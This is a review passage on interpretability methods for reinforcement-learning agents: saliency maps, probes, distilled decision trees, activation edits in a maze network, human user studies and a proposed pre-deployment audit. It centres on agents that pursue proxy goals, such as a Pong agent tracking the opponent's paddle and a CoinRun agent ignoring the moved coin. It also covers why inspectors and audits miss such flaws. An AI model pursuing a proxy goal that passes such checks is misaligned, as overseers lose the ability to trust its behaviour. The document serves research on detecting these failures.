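A *saliency map* shows how strongly each part of the screen affects the network's output. Some maps use the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Others are made by blurring or covering a patch of the screen and measuring how much the output changes.

Delfosse and colleagues' saliency maps for PPO and DQN agents in ordinary Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles. An agent that sensibly tracked the ball and watched the opponent in order to hit the ball past it could produce similar maps, but both kinds of agent failed in NoEnemy.

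The maps may have been perfectly accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network moves its paddle towards the height

T = w · (height of ball) + (1 − w) · (height of opponent's paddle).

If the agent aims its paddle at a weighted average of the ball's height (weight w) and the opponent's paddle height (weight 1 − w), an ideal saliency map would show the ball with brightness w and the opponent's paddle with brightness 1 − w. In ordinary play the two heights are nearly equal, so every w gives nearly the same target. The value of w matters when the opponent stands still at height 60 while the ball arrives at 150, because the agent's paddle meets the ball only if its centre is within 8 pixels of the ball's height.

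| w | Brightness, ball : opponent | Target height | Distance from ball | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 0 | 150 | 0 | returns it |
| 0.9 | 9 : 1 | 141 | 9 | just misses |
| 0.5 | 1 : 1 | 105 | 45 | misses |
| 0 | 0 : 1 | 60 | 90 | misses |

An agent can therefore fail even if its map shows the ball nine times as bright as the opponent. Real maps are also harder to read than this one, because they usually show how strongly an object matters but not in which direction. A network that moves its paddle towards the opponent's height can look the same as one that moves it away. The maps also don't show whether the ball influences where the paddle goes or only when it starts moving.

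### Testing what a map suggests

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers use saliency maps to explain the behaviour of deep agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three explanations themselves, on agents trained with A2C, a method related to PPO. Covering pixels can produce a screen that the game would never draw, so they used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games, to change the game's state instead.

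- *Breakout.* The map was bright around a tunnel in the wall of bricks, which seemed to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer on the left and brighter on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the pattern.
- *Score in Amidar.* In this maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed.
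- *Enemies in Amidar.* Nearby enemies seemed brighter, as one would expect of an agent that avoids them. Measurements showed no substantial link between brightness and distance, even when the researchers moved the enemies.

The displayed score is the most relevant case here, because the saliency map highlighted something that affected play. Amidar unfolds the same way every time, so an agent could use its score to tell how far along a memorized route it was. The map suggested this possibility, but showing that the agent depended on the score required changing it.

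The tests on tunnels and enemies show less about the agents, because they measured whether the saliency map's brightness changed as expected, not whether the agent's moves did. An agent might still avoid nearby enemies even if the map stays the same. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour, which seems right.

Newer measures have done better on a narrower question. In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong: the ordinary game, one with a worthless second ball, and one that gave points for returning the second ball. They averaged relevance maps over 150 frames to measure each agent's attention to each object. As a check, they sent both balls towards the agent at once,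 too far apart for it to catch both.

Agents tended to go for the ball they gave more attention. Those trained with the worthless ball still gave it some attention and sometimes chose it.

An experimenter could separate two balls by sending them in different directions, but the ball and the opponent's paddle are harder to separate. Beylier and colleagues found that many of the relevant neurons attended to the ball together with the opponent's paddle. The agent could be aiming past its opponent or using the opponent to find the ball, and the finding fits both explanations equally well. Their behavioural test can't distinguish them because it didn't vary what the opponent did.

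### Blinding a CoinRun agent

*Attribution* can also start from values inside the network instead of pixels. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) does this for the third of five image-processing layers in a PPO agent trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. It calculates how much each part of this layer raises or lowers the network's estimate of future reward, then groups the results into a few features. Several of them match objects in the game, including coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

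This explained some small errors. For example, the estimated chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

The analysis also led to a testable prediction. If the network detects buzzsaws through a particular feature, suppressing that feature should make the agent run into buzzsaws without affecting its other abilities. The researchers edited the network's weights by hand and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed because of each hazard.

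| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, since the damage was large and mostly confined to the intended hazard. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise from 0.12 to 0.97. But the edited network must still have detected many buzzsaws in some other way, because the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels when the researchers made them invisible.

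None of this revealed that the agent had the wrong goal. In ordinary levels, the coin raised the estimate of future reward, as it should. Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin, and the same published network ignored it, as did their own agents. When they repeated the attribution analysis on their own agent with the coin moved, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. It had looked important only in the position it always had during training. The attribution also explained only the critic's estimate, which doesn't choose the actions.

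The researchers found readable features only after training on many different levels. An agent trained on just 100 levels had features that focused on irrelevant background objects, and it seemed to have memorized how long each level took. Their *diversity hypothesis*, which they call highly unproven, is that readable features tend to arise if and only if the training data is varied enough. If it is true, shortcuts will be hard to find by looking for readable features, because the cues behind them never varied independently in training.

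*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses similar maps. It compares five CoinRun agents using two kinds of relevance map to understand how and why they act. Each agent interacted with only ten levels, which, if the diversity hypothesis is right, makes it hard to find features that mean the same thing elsewhere.

### The cheese channels in the maze network

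In the maze experiments, researchers knew about the wrong goal before they looked inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines how a network chooses between the cheese and the top-right corner. Langosco and colleagues had trained this network with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five area.

In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so saying that it goes to the corner oversimplifies its behaviour. A statistical model based on three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes.

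The team's longer account, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that they correctly predicted the straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after accounting for the length of the path. They also expected the network to choose the cheese less often when the fork was far from the corner, but in the full model the effect was the opposite, and they couldn't explain why.

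*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of values whose positions roughly correspond to places in the maze. In 11 channels, high values appeared where the cheese was.

Mini and colleagues tested whether these channels carried the cheese's location by replacing their values with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in only 11% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, compared with 40% when the cheese was somewhere else. Raising just one of the 32,768 values at this stage often drew the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more effectively, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

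The longer account describes another edit. The team recorded the network's internal values for a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a *cheese vector*. When they subtracted this vector from the network's internal values as the agent moved around, the agent mostly ignored the cheese. Random changes of similar size made its behaviour incoherent, so the effect wasn't due to general damage. The vector also worked in other mazes with the cheese in the same place, which suggests that it stops the network from detecting cheese at that location rather than from pursuing cheese in general. Alex Turner, one of the researchers, later found another vector that draws the agent to the top-right corner when it is added, and showed that the two edits can be combined.

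#### A channel with two possible names

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines a later layer of the same network. In mazes like those used in training, a high total activation in channel 121 meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up, so a reader could reasonably have named the channel "cheese is up".

With the cheese elsewhere, the channel often indicated the way to the top-right corner. A similar channel, number 73, shows the size of the difference. These are the results at forks where its total was high:

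| Cheese position | Right leads to the cheese | Right leads to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Top-right area, as in training | 98% | 2% |
| Elsewhere | 33% | 67% |

Part of the gap may come from the distances involved, because forks in the training-like mazes are closer to both targets on average.

Setting channel 121 to zero raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. So the channel does push the agent upwards, which often hurt its performance when the cheese was at the bottom. But this edit could not show what the channel represents. Testing the agent in mazes with the cheese outside the usual area was needed to show that "cheese is up" was the wrong name for it.

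The label "cheese-tracking" is better supported for the 11 channels because Mini and colleagues tested them with cheese in many places. In the training mazes the cheese was never far from the corner, so if they had used only those mazes, the label "near the corner" might have fitted almost as well.

### Information that a probe can find

A *probe* is a simple model trained to predict a fact about the game, such as the ball's height, from a network's internal values. If it succeeds, those values contain enough information to work out the fact, but the network may not use that information. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), probes mainly support the claim that information is present, while interventions mainly support the claim that behaviour depends on it.

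In Pong, a linear probe could recover the ball's height from a network that doesn't represent the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996, so if a network kept only the paddle's height, a linear probe would still explain 0.996² ≈ 99.2% of the variation in the ball's height. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports that linear probes explained 97% and 98% of the variation in the ball's position in two networks that simulate Pong. Those networks presumably do represent the ball, because they have to predict what the screen will show. The same result for the ball's height in a Pong-playing agent would be weak evidence that the agent represents the ball.

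Probing a different set of states can help. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) points out that a probe trained on an agent's own episodes mixes up what the network represents with which states the agent visits, and therefore also uses states from random play. This is a sensible precaution in general, but it wouldn't separate the cues in Pong, because the opponent follows the ball however badly the agent plays.

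The same work edits the network's activations along the direction the probe found and checks whether the action changes as predicted, using random edits of the same size for comparison. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit should change the targeted information without corrupting the rest. But in ordinary Pong, a probe for the ball might find the direction that encodes the opponent's paddle. Editing along that direction would move the agent's paddle as predicted, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the agent was responding to the ball.

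### Why a faithful tree can name the wrong cue

Distilled trees have the same weakness even if the vocabulary contains both cues. Fidelity is usually the share of recorded states in which the tree T and the network π choose the same action:

F(T) = Σ d(s) · [T(s) = π(s)], summed over all states s.

Here d(s) is how often state s occurs in the recordings, and the bracket is 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. A state that never occurs contributes nothing, even if the tree would do badly there.

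Take two small trees for Pong, a *ball tree* that uses the ball rule and a *paddle tree* that uses the paddle rule. In these invented states, positions are again in pixels from the top of the screen:

| State | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Own paddle | Network | Ball tree | Paddle tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 106 | 80 | down | down | down |
| 2 | 70 | 74 | 120 | up | up | up |
| 3 | 150 | 145 | 100 | down | down | down |
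| 4 | 90 | 93 | 130 | up | up | up |
| 5 (opponent stands still) | 130 | 60 | 95 | not recorded | down | up |

Both trees have 100% fidelity on the four recorded states, and a million more states of this kind wouldn't change that. The fitting procedure has to pick one of the cues, and a tiny difference in the data may determine which. If the network then outputs "down" on state 5, that supports the ball tree, while "up" supports the paddle tree. A network that averages the two heights would aim for 95 and not move, so neither tree would describe it.

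Real recordings are slightly more informative because they include moments when the agent's paddle is between the two heights and the trees disagree. But the two heights are only a few pixels apart, so a slightly different cutoff or a network that jitters the paddle around its target could hide the disagreement.

VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, lets the tree itself play, but this doesn't avoid the problem. The tree's mistakes put the agent's paddle in new places, but the opponent keeps following the ball. VIPER's emphasis on high-stakes states may even make the problem worse, because the two cues are furthest apart when the ball is travelling away from the agent and the agent's moves matter least.

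A more recent method has a similar limit. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, look for states on the boundary between two actions and query the network for its action there. For Ms. Pac-Man, they derived 36 boundary points from 1,000 episodes per agent. Boundaries are a good place to look for differences between rules, but if two cues coincide throughout those episodes, the method doesn't ensure that any boundary point separates them.

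In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to copy the same expert decisions, changing only the random seed. They then used a model checker, which works through every state that a policy can reach, to confirm which networks behaved identically. The ranking of input features by importance differed among some of the networks that behaved identically.

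The rankings came from gradients, so on their own they are open to the usual doubts about saliency. The networks' behaviour when the environment changed is better evidence. A combination of the networks could be more robust than its individual members, which would be impossible if they had all kept choosing the same actions. A state-by-state check had shown that they agreed completely in the original environment, but that agreement did not determine how they would act elsewhere.

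### Which claims need a variant test

Some claims about a network don't depend on separating cues, and ordinary play is enough to check them:

| Claim about the network | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Its output is sensitive to this part of this screen | saliency map |
| It acts like the tree in ordinary play | fidelity on new ordinary episodes |
| This internal value affects its moves | edit, compared with random edits |
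| It represents the ball separately from the opponent's paddle | probe on states where their heights differ |
| This channel stands for the cheese and not the corner | mazes with the cheese elsewhere |
| It steers by the ball and not by the opponent's paddle | its moves when their heights differ |

Testing the last three claims requires a variant of the game, or at least edited screens, because both descriptions fit the agent's behavior in ordinary play. These are the claims that matter for goal misgeneralization.

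Such a test can be as simple as redrawing the opponent's paddle in a different position on a few hundred recorded screens. A saliency map, probe or distilled tree can help researchers choose which object to move.

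## Whether people can spot a flawed agent from an explanation

The people who found the faults in Pong, Kangaroo and DistShift had built the methods and trained the agents. For reading policies to become a routine check, people without that background will have to find faults too. Researchers have tested such people, but mostly with pictures and videos of deep agents rather than with readable policies.

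### The agent that couldn't see its own ship

The closest thing to a test of whether people can spot a flawed agent uses the Atari game Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship sideways and shoots descending aliens. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) trained a normal agent and a flawed one that couldn't see its own ship. The two had almost the same average score. Some other kinds of blindness were too easy to notice. For example, an agent that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers.

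The explanations were *counterfactual images*. If the agent moves left on some screen, a network generates a slightly altered screen on which the agent would supposedly move right, and highlights mark the differences. A comparison group saw real frames instead. For each screen, the researchers searched 25 million recorded steps for the most similar moment when the agent had acted differently.

Sixty people who weren't experts in machine learning took part, 30 in each group. They played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning. They then studied 20 screens with explanations, ten per agent, and ticked the objects each agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a chart of their answers, they chose again which agent was malfunctioning.

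| Explanation | Correct after the videos | Correct after the explanations | Couldn't tell, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 3 → 1 |
| Real frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 2 → 7 |

With the generated images, 60% of participants also identified what the flawed agent couldn't see, which none had managed after the videos. Olson and colleagues write in one place that both the generated images and the real frames helped significantly, but their own counts for the real frames contradict this.

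Both groups had the same practice and the same chart, so the difference between them is good evidence that the generated images helped. But the task was much easier than inspecting an unknown agent. Participants knew that exactly one of the two agents was flawed, and they chose the flaw from a list of four objects. The clue was also obvious, because the generated images for the flawed agent never changed the ship's position.

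A later measurement suggests that participants relied mostly on this clue. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) applied the same image generator to the same two agents and checked whether each altered screen led the agent to take the intended action. This happened only 17% to 18% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance with six possible actions. Participants therefore found the flaw even though most of the images were wrong about what the agent would do. Such images would probably help less with an agent that sees every object but uses one of them for the wrong purpose.

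### Working out an agent's goal

Huber and colleagues used agents with different goals instead, because people can identify a blind agent by looking for an object it ignores. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One learned from the game's score, which favours eating blue ghosts. Another earned reward only for power pills, and the third earned a small reward for every step it survived. Participants saw five screens per agent, with the action it took on each, and picked the objects they thought mattered most to its strategy.

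People who saw no counterfactual images averaged 0.8 points out of 3, those who saw images from the older generator averaged 1.18, and those who saw images from a new generator averaged 1.65. Some of this gain may come from excluding less attentive people from the new generator's group. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and excluded, among others, anyone who never looked at the counterfactual images. In total, they excluded seven people from the new generator's group and none from the group without images.

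The better understanding didn't help participants choose which of two agents should play for them. The groups did about equally well, whether the goal was to score more points or to survive longer.

#### Reward breakdowns

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave people more direct information about what an agent expects to gain. Their agents estimate the future reward of an action *a* in state *s* separately for each source of reward *c*, then add the estimates:

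Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q_c(*s*, *a*), summed over all sources *c*.

In a driving game, the agent earned rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. Only some participants saw a bar chart of the estimated reward from each. The researchers also varied which moments people saw, showing either common ones or those where the best action was expected to earn much more than the worst.

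The reward-breakdown bars helped people identify the agents' priorities in both the driving game and Ms. Pac-Man. Showing people selected important moments also helped in Ms. Pac-Man, but less than the bars did. Septon and colleagues chose reward breakdowns because people in an earlier study had trouble interpreting saliency maps.

This method suits misspecified rewards better than goal misgeneralization. If designers separated the rewards in Kangaroo, the bars could show that an agent expects more reward from punching monkeys than from reaching the joey. In CoinRun, every bar would be labeled "coin", even for an agent that runs past the coin.

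#### Four explanations compared

The most direct comparison of explanation methods is by Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. One hundred people recruited online saw a screen with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from these four, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Each person answered four questions per method.

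| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Description of rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

People did better than guessing on all four goals only with the video. The reward description helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, because that was the only goal with negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Yet people were confident in almost half of their answers about the maps, and those answers were no better than guesses. A person's confidence that they understand an agent is therefore poor evidence that the agent is sound.

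The most successful explanation, the video, was also the closest to watching the agent play. That is discouraging for detecting shortcuts, because an agent with a proxy goal looks normal in ordinary play. Even in this study, where the goals were meant to produce visibly different play, accuracy with the video was 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts but only 40.5% for eating dots, which people often confused with eating pills and ghosts.

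### When readers don't know what to suspect

Participants in these studies knew what kind of answer they were looking for. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a more practical task, where people who aren't AI experts look for the cause of an agent's unwanted action. But that task still begins with a visible failure, and the Pong agent showed none because it was winning.

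In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used image classifiers to test how much spotting a flaw depends on already suspecting it. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class, so that networks could recognize the class by that cue. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

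They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible irrelevant cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of these:

- saliency maps
- TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures
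- the training pictures that most influenced the network's answer
- the network's answers alone.

These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | No warning: sound | No warning: faulty | Warning: sound | Warning: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty networks. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for readers who don't know the cue. Their table is slightly more encouraging, since unwarned people with saliency maps or TCAV scores rated faulty networks a point lower than sound ones. But they still gave the faulty networks middling ratings, which would be unlikely to stop a deployment.

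Saliency maps can also raise false alarms. When the researchers added a tag to pictures, the maps often highlighted it even for sound networks, which ignored it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations of this kind may reveal unknown cues. But it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and a person may not notice a difference that a score can detect.

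The finding probably carries over to saliency maps of game agents. The opponent's paddle is on every ordinary Pong screen, which helps the inspector, whereas a tag appears only in some pictures, so a reader might never see an explanation of one that contains it. But a highlighted paddle is harder to recognise as a sign of a flaw, because watching the opponent looks like good play, while a highlighted tag looks wrong as soon as someone notices it.

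It applies less well to decision trees, which show the cues they use whether or not the reader suspects them. The reader still has to recognize that a cue is the wrong one, and someone must have included that cue in the tree's vocabulary, just as TCAV's users have to supply the concept. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent study with trees.

### Following a tree by hand

User studies of readable policies have mostly tested whether people can predict what the policy will do. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend this kind of prediction as an objective test, but point out that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal. Someone who understands each action may still miss the overall plan.

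*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) compares three forms of a driving policy: a tree, a written paragraph and a neural network. On both simulated roads, people worked out the policy's output more accurately and much faster from the tree or paragraph than from the network. In an earlier comparison, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva, Killian and colleagues had to give participants a simpler network than planned because the original was too complicated to work through on paper. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) reports that ten people using extracted rules correctly predicted a driving policy's steering more often than chance, but calls this a minimal experiment.

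Two studies used Ms. Pac-Man decision trees with unnamed features. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* reports a similar study with 50 participants. In both, people followed a tree to an action in four trials and then rated how much they trusted it. Following a tree mostly means comparing numbers with cutoffs, which someone can do perfectly without knowing what any of the features mean. The questions printed in *ReShap* give no value for feature 13, which the published tree tests first, so participants probably used a different tree.

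*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) uses a scoring rule that would better suit studies of flaw detection. Participants predict an agent's actions in two phases, giving four answers per phase and rating their confidence in each from 0.2 to 1. Correct answers add that confidence to the phase's score, and wrong answers subtract it. The final result is the second phase's score minus the first's, so an explanation that only made people more confident in wrong answers would get a negative score.

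### What tree size and path length measure

*Simulatability* is the ability to work through a policy by hand. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of the term: how easily a person can compute the action for one state, and how easily they can read the whole policy. User studies are expensive, so researchers often count the nodes or rules in the whole policy instead, or use the average decision path length, which is the average number of conditions checked per action.

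These two measures can differ greatly. Marton and colleagues contrast VIPER's trees, which have about 1,000 nodes, with SYMPOL's, which average 50.5 after pruning. About half the nodes in a tree are leaves, so if both trees were perfectly balanced, an action would take

log₂(500) ≈ 9 tests in the larger tree and log₂(25) ≈ 4.6 in the smaller one.

The larger tree would take 20 times as long to read in full but only about twice as long to follow for one action. The comparison also mixes different tasks. On Marton and colleagues' own tasks, trees distilled from networks averaged 60.3 nodes with a depth limit of five and 291.6 with a limit of eight. SYMPOL's advantage over the depth-five trees was therefore modest.

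Emunds and colleagues report both measures for their system NEXUS, whose readable rules choose among neural skills. In Seaquest, they compare it with NUDGE, an older system whose logic rules choose game actions directly.

| Policy | Rules | Conditions in total | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, fixed rules | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, rules and learned choice | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

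The counts for NEXUS exclude the neural skills, which contain everything that NUDGE's extra rules spell out. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a study with human readers to future work.

Kohler and colleagues propose estimating how easy a policy is to understand from its size in bytes and the time a computer needs to choose an action with it. They first rewrite each policy as a plain sequence of basic operations, because otherwise a policy that does a lot of arithmetic in a single command would look as simple as one that does almost no arithmetic. They report that, with this rewriting, the measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies about which kinds of policy people find easier to understand.

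Tree size and path length don't measure whether readers can find faults. A Pong tree that compares the agent's paddle with the ball has the same size and path length as one that compares the agent's paddle with the opponent's. Replacing every concept name with F1, F2 and so on would also leave both measures unchanged, but readers could no longer recognize that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle.

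Which measure matters more depends on the fault. In Pong, one path through the tree was enough to raise the suspicion. In DistShift, the fault was that the tree never tested for the goal. A reader can confirm that a test is missing only by reading the whole tree, so short paths help little with that kind of fault.

### Language models as readers

Language models could read far more policies than people can. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to measure how readable a program is. One copy of the model explains the program in everyday language, and another tries to rebuild it from the explanation. A third copy checks the explanation for programming jargon, so that the first can't simply dictate the code. The score for a program π is

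B(π, π′),

where π′ is the rebuilt program and B measures how similarly the two behave, for instance by the share of game states in which they choose the same action. The researchers keep the best of five attempts.

Bashir and colleagues tested the score on 20 computer-written and 10 human-written policies for MicroRTS, a small strategy game. The more useless lines they added to the programs, the lower the scores fell. The score therefore seems to track readability, at least for GPT-4. The researchers caution that a program that is clear to a language model may not be clear to a beginner who knows less about the game.

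A high score doesn't mean that the policy is sound. Suppose a Pong program moves its paddle to the height of the opponent's paddle. The first copy could explain this as "stay level with your opponent", and the second could rebuild the program exactly from that explanation, earning a perfect score of 1. But the explanation would describe the fault in plain words. A natural next step would be to give the explanation and the game's manual to another model and ask which rules make no sense for the stated aim.

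Bashir and colleagues didn't try this. In Kintsugi, the system for checked edits to readable policies, a language model looks for faults, but only after failed test runs. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so they can probably understand a small tree well enough. They may still misjudge it, and a test would have to include sound policies as well as faulty ones. A model that flagged every mention of the opponent's paddle would catch the Pong shortcut, but it would also flag agents that use the opponent's position only to aim.

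## Using policy inspection as a check before deployment

The Pong and DistShift cases suggest a procedure that developers could apply to any agent whose policy is small enough to read. No published study follows the whole procedure, but the two research teams carried out most of the steps between them. The Pong agent is the best example because Delfosse and colleagues found, tested and repaired its fault.

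### An audit of the Pong agent

1. Write down the intended cues before looking at the policy. A Pong agent should place its paddle according to the height and direction of the ball. It may use the opponent's position to aim, but not to find the ball.
2. Obtain a readable policy. This agent's network already takes named concepts as input, so VIPER can turn it into a decision tree.
3. Compare the tree with the list. The auditor looks for tests of cues that aren't on the list, and for listed cues that the tree never tests. One printed path compares the heights of the two paddles, which the list allows only for aiming.
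4. Turn the suspicion into a predicted failure. If the agent finds the ball by watching the opponent, its paddle should move level with a motionless opponent and let the ball go past.
5. Build a variant that separates the two cues. LazyEnemy does this, and JAXtari can switch it on with a single setting. A short hand-written policy that follows only the ball should still do well there.
6. Test the agent against a pass mark set in advance, and record where its paddle goes as well as the score.
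7. Repair the fault, here by removing the opponent from the object list and training a new agent.
8. Read the new policy from the beginning, because it may rely on a different proxy.

The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Listing intended cues | no direct test on policies; a warning about irrelevant cues helped some readers in a study of image classifiers |
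| Obtaining a readable policy | many tasks, often with some loss of score |
| Reading it | three reported faults, only one involving a cue that nobody had already named |
| Predicting a failure | Pong and DistShift |
| Building a variant | hundreds exist, but few target a cue that someone found by reading |
| Testing | a clear collapse in Pong, two published runs in DistShift |
| Repairing | Pong, DistShift and Kangaroo, though other changes accompanied the repair in Pong and Kangaroo |
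| Reading again | DistShift, where the new tree has weaknesses that nobody seems to have tested |

Listing the intended cues is easier than listing every possible proxy. In the Pong case, Delfosse and colleagues noticed the comparison between the paddles before they looked closely at how the opponent moves, so they couldn't have put the opponent's paddle on a list of known proxies. A short list of what the agent ought to use would still have made the comparison look suspicious.

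The list also makes it harder to explain a bad rule away afterwards as good play.

### What a pass would mean

Before relying on this audit, a developer needs to know how often it catches flawed agents and how often it rejects sound ones. Nobody has measured either rate for readable policies, so the following numbers are invented to illustrate what the rates would mean in practice.

Suppose that 20 of 100 agents are flawed. The audit catches 70% of the flawed agents and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

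| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Passed | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 78 agents that pass the audit, 6 (about 7.7%) are flawed, compared with 20% of all agents. Passing is therefore evidence that an agent is sound, but it isn't conclusive. Rejection isn't conclusive either, since 8 of the 22 rejected agents are sound.

The result depends heavily on how common flaws are among the agents being audited. If 60 of the 100 agents were flawed, an audit with the same accuracy would pass 18 of them along with 36 sound ones, so a third of the approved agents would be flawed. A high rate of flaws is plausible for Atari agents, because their scores often collapse in modified games.

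#### Measuring the rates

An unknown detection rate also makes it hard to estimate how many flaws remain. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that dividing the number of flaws an audit finds by its detection rate *p* corrects for the ones it misses. If an audit catches 70% of all flaws and confirms 14, the estimated total is 14/0.7 = 20. Without knowing *p*, the developer can conclude only that there are at least 14.

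Measuring *p* takes a fair number of agents with planted flaws. If readers caught 14 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate would be about 46% to 88%. In the example above, the share of flawed agents among those that pass could then be anywhere from 3% to 13%. Narrowing the interval to roughly 10 percentage points either way would take about 80 such agents. The test would also need a similar number of sound agents to measure false alarms.

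#### Flaws that every reader misses

Readers with an average hit rate of 70% can still miss every agent with a certain kind of flaw. Suppose a second reader with the same rates inspects every agent, and either reader can reject it. If the two readers' mistakes are independent, the second catches about 4 of the 6 flawed agents that the first missed. But if those 6 agents rely on cues that aren't in the concept vocabulary, the second reader misses them too, as would any additional readers.

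Planted flaws can't fully solve this problem, but experimenters could make the test more realistic by having one team choose the proxies and another separately choose the vocabulary. Some planted cues would then be missing from the trees, as some natural ones presumably are. The hit rate would probably be lower, but it would be a better guide to what readers might miss.

#### Deciding what counts as a failure

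The audit also needs a rule for turning test results into a decision. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires a low reward but doesn't formally specify how low. This matters in borderline cases. In LazyEnemy, one PPO agent with object masks went from winning by 18 points to winning by 12. It kept about 84% of its lead over random play, so it would pass a rule that allows a 20% loss and fail one that allows 10%.

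The developer must then decide whether a pass is good enough. Let *k* be the harm from deploying a flawed agent divided by the benefit from deploying a sound one. Deployment is worthwhile on average only if the number of sound agents per flawed agent is greater than *k*:

| What the developer knows | Sound : flawed | Deploy if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 80 : 20 | 4 |
| Agent passed | 72 : 6 | 12 |
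| Agent rejected | 8 : 14 | 0.57 |

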